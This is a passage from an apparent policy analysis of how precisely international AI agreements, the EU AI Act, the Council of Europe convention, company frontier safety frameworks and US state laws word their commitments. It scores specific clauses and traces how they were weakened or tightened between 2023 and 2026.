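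The UK more likely declined because it did not want to sign without the United States, although the government gave a different reason. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that the UK should "strongly consider" declining if the United States declined. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia had also endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from Canada's list for Paris. All three appear on the list for New Delhi.

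### Who removed frontier risk from the texts

The practical veto might explain why the language on inclusion and global governance disappeared, but it doesn't easily explain the loss of references to frontier risk, which had already been dropped in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed the Seoul pledge on thresholds. By the time of the Paris summit the new US administration had little interest in the subject, but the French hosts also had their own reasons to drop it. The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

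*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) lists the known cuts to the Paris drafts, which concerned human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. These cuts resemble the American complaints, so France may have been trying, unsuccessfully, to win over the new administration. No draft published so far shows France giving up a passage on severe risk under pressure.

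The programme is further evidence of this. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that the organisers left out any follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. A more favourable account in eTrade for all described the reframing as "a leap forward" from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones. In both accounts, the host chose the change of focus. A text can therefore become vague about a danger because the government drafting it would rather discuss something else, even if no state vetoes a precise sentence.

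India's case is less clear, because its own priorities and American preferences coincided. India wanted a summit about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and the United States wanted no regulation, so neither had a reason to revive the Seoul thresholds.

### What the vague Bletchley text made possible

The best argument for the Bletchley declaration is what came with it. In a statement to Parliament after the summit, a British minister listed two other results: a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The report became the International AI Safety Report. Other governments set up their own institutes, and in Seoul the leaders stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network". That sentence scores one, but the network first met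 six months later.

On this view, the wording had to be vague for both China and the United States to take part. A draft that required testing might have kept one or both away. In that case, there would have been no joint recognition of catastrophic risk, and the scientific report might have been less international. The argument is persuasive for the report, since a shared account of the evidence is more useful if rival governments have a stake in it. A government can also contribute to a report without first agreeing to limit its own companies.

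The case for crediting the declaration is weaker for the institutes. The UK founded its own institute without needing anyone's consent, and the declaration mentions neither the institutes nor the report by name. The meeting itself may have led to both, and a short chair's statement might have worked as well as a negotiated declaration.

China's part in the process was also limited from the start. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies on the second day at Bletchley Park to discuss testing new models. China was not in this group, which also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and it was not a founding member of the institute network. It endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, but *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that it barely took part in the New Delhi summit. The broad declarations kept China loosely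 involved in the summits while a smaller group did the technical work.

Both results have lasted longer than the language that accompanied them. The first full safety report, with over a hundred contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit, where the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. A second report followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

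The AI safety institutes survived under new names. Days after the Paris summit, the UK's became the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network dropped "safety" from its title that December and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The British institute still publishes research on frontier models. Governments seem to have found it easier to continue funding tests than to keep saying publicly that the tests are for safety.

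### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and has two priorities, which are to use AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and to develop and use it reliably and responsibly. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the government has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out these aims and expects to spend nearly six million francs.

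The second priority allows the summit to address frontier risk but doesn't require it to. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that the New Delhi principles lack accountability mechanisms and looks to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel to supply them, but the United States has already publicly rejected that route. Switzerland could instead return to the Seoul pledge, which it signed, and ask the other signatories for the proposals on thresholds that they had hoped to develop before February 2025. That would revive the only commitment on severe risk in the summit series with a target date, though Switzerland would have to decide whether it was worth another American refusal.

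## The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Governments may word summit declarations and UN resolutions loosely because these texts are not binding. Two binding texts from 2024 help test this explanation. On 17 May the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI. Four days later EU governments gave the AI Act final approval. All 27 EU members also belong to the Council of Europe, so the same governments were working on a treaty by consensus in Strasbourg and on a law under majority rules in Brussels.

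The AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament, which passed it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It also needed a qualified majority of EU governments, meaning at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of Europe's 46 members could vote on the convention but worked towards consensus. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers without a vote. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks, identifies the two dominant parties as the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members.

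### How the treaty came to treat companies separately

The first drafts covered both public bodies and private companies. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the clause through the published drafts, and Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) quotes a leaked American proposal. The last two rows of the table come from the draft published in December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) and the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024).

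| Date | Version | Treatment of companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 and early 2023 | Zero draft and its revision | The treaty applies "regardless of whether" the actors are public or private |
| June 2023 | US proposal | The treaty covers public bodies, and each state may declare that it also covers others |
| July 2023 | Consolidated draft | No direct regulation of companies |
| December 2023 | Draft with three options | Full coverage, "appropriate steps" on private activities, or steps to address their risks "progressively" |
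| March 2024 | Final draft | Each state "shall address risks and impacts" from private actors and declare how |

The US government said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors. According to Hoxtell, this was roughly what the president could deliver without new legislation. American industry wanted the same limit. The software industry association SIIA and two other trade groups urged the secretary of state not to support binding duties on companies.

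Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position, as did Israel, according to Euractiv. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that by early 2024 all five countries, including the United States, were threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Four of the five had no vote, but as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* explains, the treaty would have had less reach without their signatures.

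The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* describes an EU offer to let states exempt companies from some duties for a limited time. Opting out can have the same legal effect as declining to opt in, but it differs politically because a government that opts out has to announce that it is exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

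Stoyanova cautions that the influence of individual states is hard to document because the Council of Europe keeps their negotiating positions secret. The case for American responsibility therefore rests on press leaks and Hoxtell's interviews. These agree closely, and the change in the July 2023 draft came a month after the American proposal.

Hoxtell calls the result a victory for the opt-in model, but it is vaguer than what the United States asked for. Under the American proposal, a state that made no declaration would have had no duties concerning private companies. That rule was narrow but clear. The Commission refused to exclude companies entirely, so the final treaty obliges every party to "address" the risks companies create. A party can do so by applying the treaty's principles to companies or "by taking other appropriate measures". According to the official explanatory report, which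 Stoyanova quotes, these may include voluntary measures.

The duty to address risks scores one point on the five-question test because it names who must act. This duty let the Americans say that the treaty put no new obligations on their companies, while the Europeans could say that the treaty had not ignored those companies.

The requirement to declare an approach is more precise. It scores three points because it specifies who must make the declaration, what it must contain and when it is due (at signature or ratification). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed three declarations in October 2026. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any, so its declaration largely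 repeats the clause it was meant to make specific. The other 18 signatories can wait until ratification to make theirs, and any party can change its declaration later.

### When the Europeans were the reluctant side

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, but the EU did not. According to Hoxtell, American officials argued that covering it would keep out governments, such as China's, that would not accept limits on their security services. But EU members had already insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

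Most of the options in the December draft would have let a state exempt activities that protect its "essential" national security interests, "if" those activities complied with human rights law. The final treaty drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which reads more like an assumption than a condition. These changes made the exemption wider and easier to use, though its meaning is still fairly clear.

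The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's majority voting made no difference here, because most governments wanted the exemption.

### The Act's rules for the most capable models

The treaty has no separate rules for frontier models. The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold without a new law.

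Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply in August 2025 and the power to fine a year later.

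Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code gives them two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and ten if someone has died. This raises the score of the reporting duty from three to five. The Code is voluntary, however, and a developer that doesn't sign it can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Code also omits a very important number, the acceptable level of systemic risk, which each company sets for itself and has to justify to the AI Office.

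The table compares provisions on similar subjects, using the Act's wording without the Code.

| Subject | Convention | Score | AI Act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | States "shall address risks and impacts" from private actors | 1 | Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold | 5 |
| Risk assessment | States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | 1 | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks | 3 |
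| Chatbots | States must "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people know they are dealing with AI | 1 | Developers must make sure people know by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | 4 |
| Bans | States must assess the need to ban uses that they consider incompatible with human rights | 1 | Nobody may sell or use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | 4 |
| Reporting | States must report to the other parties within two years of joining | 4 | Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" | 3 |

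The treaty is binding, but its four sentences that score one point are as vague as most of the requests to governments in the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolutions. Its one precise duty is to write a report, which takes a government little effort. The December draft had no such duty, so the negotiators must have added it in the last three months, while they were still arguing about companies.

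Part of the gap in scores arises because a treaty places duties on states, which then decide what to require of companies, whereas an EU regulation applies to companies directly. The treaty requires each state to set up its own oversight body. The Commission, national authorities and the EU's courts enforce the Act, so it gets the point for specifying who checks compliance. Even without that point, the Act would score higher on the first four subjects.

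### Vague terms and late standards

The Act also has many vague terms. Developers of the most capable models must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and use testing methods that reflect the "state of the art". For high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, the remaining risk must be "acceptable". EU legislators left most of these terms for technical bodies to define.

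For high-risk systems, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations that write industrial standards. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the Code of Practice instead, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

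Majority voting can therefore leave a disagreement for others to settle. Legislators who could not agree on an acceptable level of risk, or didn't know enough to set one, could still pass the AI Act because someone else would set the level. But "acceptable" in the Act differs from "appropriate" in the convention, because the EU's system can eventually define "acceptable" in a way that companies must follow. Under the convention, a future Conference of the Parties may discuss interpretation and propose amendments. Any government can also choose whether to use HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks.

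### What has changed since 2025

The EU loosened the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the law also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations.

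IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported that talks on the amendment broke down once, partly over how to treat AI in products such as toys. Without a deal, the August 2026 deadline would have applied while the standards were still missing, which would have been awkward for everyone. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval later that month.

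These delays weaken the Act without making it vaguer, since 2 December 2027 is as definite as any date in August 2026. The duties for the most capable models kept their dates. The amendment also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

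The treaty has moved more slowly. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three-month wait. Even with four more ratifications in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027. Since the EU signed on behalf of its members and none of them has signed separately, the three Council of Europe ratifications will probably come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

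### How much the voting rule explains

The bans are the best evidence that the voting rule mattered. The first draft of the treaty prohibited some forms of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the articles on prohibited practices too ambitious. Malta thought social scoring needed regulating, but not in a law about technology. By December 2023 the ban had become a bracketed duty to create "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban", and under the final treaty states only have to assess whether they need one.

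Malta's complaint also covered the other AI laws then under discussion, including the EU's. But Malta could not block the EU AI Act alone, and Article 5 of the Act bans social scoring. The drafts don't show whether Malta or Japan caused the ban's removal from the treaty, or whether other governments also objected in private.

Majority voting may also have influenced the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for company codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. If the Act had required unanimity, any one of the three could have held out for codes of conduct. But blocking an EU law takes at least four governments, so the three could not do it alone, even with almost half of the EU's population. All 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, though unanimity was not required.

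The voting rule can't explain why the United States succeeded in Strasbourg and largely failed in Brussels, because the country had no vote in either place. In October 2022 it sent European officials a paper asking for, among other things, a broader exemption for general-purpose AI (Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*). The Act instead gained a chapter on general-purpose AI models. In 2025 the new administration pressed the Commission and several governments not to adopt the draft Code of Practice as it stood, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The Commission published a final Code that July. The American government had much more influence over the treaty because the Europeans wanted its signature. The Act doesn't need that signature, since American companies have to comply to sell in the EU.

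Some of the treaty's vagueness was also deliberate from the start. In 2020, before negotiations began, a Council of Europe study set out the case for a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles. Stoyanova summarises its reasons: detailed duties might be premature, more states would join a general text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Hoxtell adds that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred a treaty with many parties to an ambitious one. They gave up little by accepting loose wording, because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Many of them would probably have voted for a fairly general text even under majority rule.

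The voting rule therefore probably explains a small part of the difference, mainly in the bans and perhaps in the survival of the model rules. The need for American participation explains more of the clause on companies than the voting rule does, and the EU's institutions and market explain most of the difference in enforcement. If the Council of Europe's members had voted to cover companies by default, they would probably have lost the American signature. They have gained little from that signature so far, and Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the current administration.

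## Agreements among smaller groups of states and companies

Governments can leave out a reluctant party and write a firmer text with the willing ones, rather than weaken the text to keep that party in, as the Council of Europe did. In the five-state example, leaving out the most reluctant state raised the testing rule from 2 to 5. A willing group should also need fewer vague words, because its members have less disagreement to cover up.

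Four cases give a rough test of this: the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, an American-led declaration on military AI, and the texts from three summits on military AI.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

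Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

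The promise to publish scores three on the five-question test because it specifies the actor, the act and the date. That is a higher score than the pledge on thresholds that ministers signed at the same summit received. The promise not to develop or deploy scores two, for the actor and the act. It gets no point for a threshold because each company sets its own, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether its own models stay below it.

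A company could therefore keep the second promise by choosing a threshold that no model would ever reach. The drafters seem to have noticed this problem, since the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the changes and their reasons.

### How many companies followed through

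*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were original signatories. The other six original signatories were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

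METR also recorded what each framework contains. The right-hand column below matches its lists against the original signatories.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Original signatories (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Any published framework | 12 | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 8 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 6 |

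All sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to set conditions for halting both the development and deployment of models, but only six had done so: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six include several of the companies with the most important models.

Some of these frameworks predate the pledge. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted similar ones within months. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The pledge probably had more influence on the other seven signatories. xAI's first version, for instance, dates from February 2025, the month of the deadline.

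A company can also publish a framework that commits it to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Low scores were likely, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that most companies could have promised much more.

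Many of the low scores reflect vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would do so "as appropriate". Each company wrote its own document, which no other company or government could veto, but most still chose the kind of wording that people usually blame on consensus.

Technical uncertainty explains part of this. Stelling and colleagues found that companies were more specific about protecting their models from theft, where they could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, than about preventing misuse. The best available practices would score 74% on preventing theft and 40% on preventing misuse. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for vagueness about who makes decisions and who checks them. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet the median score for governance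 was only 20%.

### What happened to the frameworks in 2025 and 2026

Four leading companies have since revised their frameworks in ways that weakened some commitments. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's change, and Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Williams and Freund analysed Anthropic's revision for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

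| Company | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of models above "medium risk" | Release of "high risk" models with safeguards; possible release of "critical risk" models if a rival already has one | Less demanding |
| xAI, August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" | Optional |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research threshold of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Vaguer |
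| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would not train or deploy a model without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No general promise to pause | Less demanding |

Some revisions also made commitments stricter. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its update brought "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, although it made at least one vaguer by replacing a figure with "historical rates". In April 2026 the company began to track some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse risks (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

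The Seoul text allowed revisions but required companies to explain them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they examined at xAI and Google DeepMind, so both companies seem to have fallen short of this requirement too. Anthropic explained its changes at length.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments were moving slowly. Third, some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic now lists these tougher safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

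The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote had since 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but ended up fairly positive about it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

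The new policy is in some ways more precise. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which scores three for the actor, the act and the timing. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in special cases. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. The threshold for automated AI research rose from replacing an entry-level researcher to compressing two years of progress into one, but both versions are fairly clear. Overall, the new policy requires less than the old one but is no vaguer.

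However, it is hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, and no one has the authority to rule on whether Anthropic broke it.

### From a company's promise to a state's law

In September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made the published framework a legal duty. The act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer that breaks its own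 framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

This makes the Seoul promise legally binding and gives someone the power to enforce it. It scores four, compared with three for the Seoul promise, and misses a point that the Seoul promise also missed because the developer still defines its own thresholds.

New York and Illinois followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it might fill in some details that California leaves to the companies. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs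 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act adds a yearly audit of each developer's safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The states did this although President Trump had warned them not to regulate AI (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

The laws draw partly on the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic and GovAI's researchers both make this connection, and the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires frameworks, draws on them too. The Seoul pledge's own contribution is harder to judge, since California's bill grew out of a working group that the governor convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. At the least, because of the pledge, most of the companies the law would affect had already written a framework by 2025, so they could not easily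 argue that requiring one was impractical.

All three states pass laws by majority vote, and California's bill passed by large majorities of 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Even so, the laws were weakened before enactment. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further. Andrews describes similar pressure in New York in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text there required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed.

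In both states the governor could veto the bill, so supporters needed more than a majority. But the governors' influence did not produce vague laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complaining that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Someone who wants a weak declaration can ask for vague wording. In a law with fines, vague wording is a risk to the companies, because a prosecutor or a court might read it strictly. Opponents of a strict law therefore have a reason to ask for narrow, exact wording.

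Companies still write the frameworks, though, and a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. OpenAI and Anthropic now each publish a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) explains that its older framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the new one describes how the company meets those requirements. If courts treat only the newer documents as binding, the states will enforce the more cautious version of each company's commitments.

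### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 is a small group of seven rich democracies plus the European Union. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, the main product of its Hiroshima Process. The first of the code's eleven actions is to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. That action scores one point, for the actor, which is no better than the equivalent clause in the Council of Europe's convention.

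The governments that wrote the code called on companies to take these actions but didn't promise to take any themselves. They also allowed each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way.

The G7 has since tried to improve monitoring of the code without rewriting it. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting questionnaire, which opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations describe their own practices in it, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports.

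This is a modest tightening, because readers can now compare how different developers handle incidents or test their models, which the code alone did not allow. But participation is voluntary, and developers describe their own conduct. The code also doesn't say how much testing is enough, so it is hard to show from a company's published answers that it has fallen short.

The OECD launched a second version of the Hiroshima Process reporting framework on 2 June 2026. OECD (2026) describes a simpler process and a better interface, meant to help small and medium-sized companies take part, and invites participants to update their reports every year. These changes may well bring in more reports, but they do little to make the commitments stricter, and small companies are not the ones building frontier models. The French presidency of the G7 announced the launch in a press release, but the leaders'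 texts from the Évian summit that month did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The project now seems to depend more on the OECD's staff than on the heads of government who started it.

### Military AI

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It drafted the text itself, consulted other governments, and opened a revised version for endorsement that November. More than fifty states eventually joined, most of them American allies and partners.

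The February version stated that countries should maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. That scores two, like the similar demand in the UN's 2025 resolution. The sponsor dropped the sentence from the November version while seeking signatures, although no procedure required this. The sentence would not have restricted most of the endorsing states, since only a few have nuclear weapons, but it was one of the few in the text with an obvious meaning. In the revised declaration, the provision for "appropriate and rigorous testing" of military AI also scores two, while "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" scores one because the reviews are only an example.

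The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023, and a similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. The Seoul text restored the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions in nearly the same words. The United States endorsed the Seoul text, but China did not, although it had endorsed the one in The Hague.

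Spain wanted the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to its foreign ministry's *Summit 2026*. Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 (41%) signed the declaration, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Others joined later, and the running list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. This is consistent with the "more than 40" in *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*, by the Dutch think tank HCSS. If all the later signatories attended the summit, a little over half of the states present have now endorsed the declaration. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

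The text these countries stayed away from is mild, with 20 non-binding principles. In its opening lines, REAIM (2026) states that military AI is expected to help protect civilians "when appropriately applied" and to improve compliance with international law "as applicable". Another principle encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". This caveat is almost identical to the one in Linos and Pegram's example, and it lowers the sentence's score to one point.

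Reuters reported that some governments were uncomfortable with the document even though it was not binding. That would fit the theory, because the hosts would have lost some signatures by making the text more concrete. But the American absence probably had little to do with the wording. Two months earlier, the United States had opposed the UN's mild resolution on the same subject, so it might well have refused a vaguer text too.

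| Text | Who wrote it | Commitment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Companies and two host governments | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | 3 |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Companies and two host governments | Don't develop or deploy if risks exceed the company's own thresholds | 2 |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 | Take "appropriate measures" against risks | 1 |
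| Political declaration, February 2023 | United States | Keep human control of nuclear decisions | 2 |
| Political declaration, November 2023 | United States, after consultations | Test military AI in an "appropriate and rigorous" way | 2 |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | Spain, with the participating states | Share information "where consistent with national security" | 1 |

These scores overlap with those of the UN's requests to governments, which ranged from zero to two. Only the company pledge scores clearly better, because it calls for a document.

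### Why small groups still write vaguely

A small group may still include unwilling members. The G7 did not choose its members for their readiness to regulate AI, and it too works by consensus. In October 2023 the European Union was negotiating binding rules on general-purpose models, while the United States relied largely on voluntary commitments from companies. A code that let each jurisdiction take its own approach suited both. The argument for smaller groups holds only if members join because they accept a particular rule, as the three most willing states do in the five-state example.

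Founders also tend to want more members. A declaration that only its founders endorse looks like a failure, and the texts on military AI were open to any state. Founders therefore write for governments that have not yet joined. The same pressure led sponsors in the General Assembly to soften resolutions they could have passed anyway. It may be stronger in a small group, which has no automatic claim to speak for anyone else. A group can resist it by fixing the text first and then inviting others to sign it unchanged. Spain came closer to doing this than the United States had in 2023, and ended up with fewer signatures.

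The company frameworks had one author each and needed no signatures, so neither explanation fits them. The difficulty there was competition. Anthropic argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also tied some of their decisions to what other models can already do. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards under such clauses, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report a reasonable reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful competitors.

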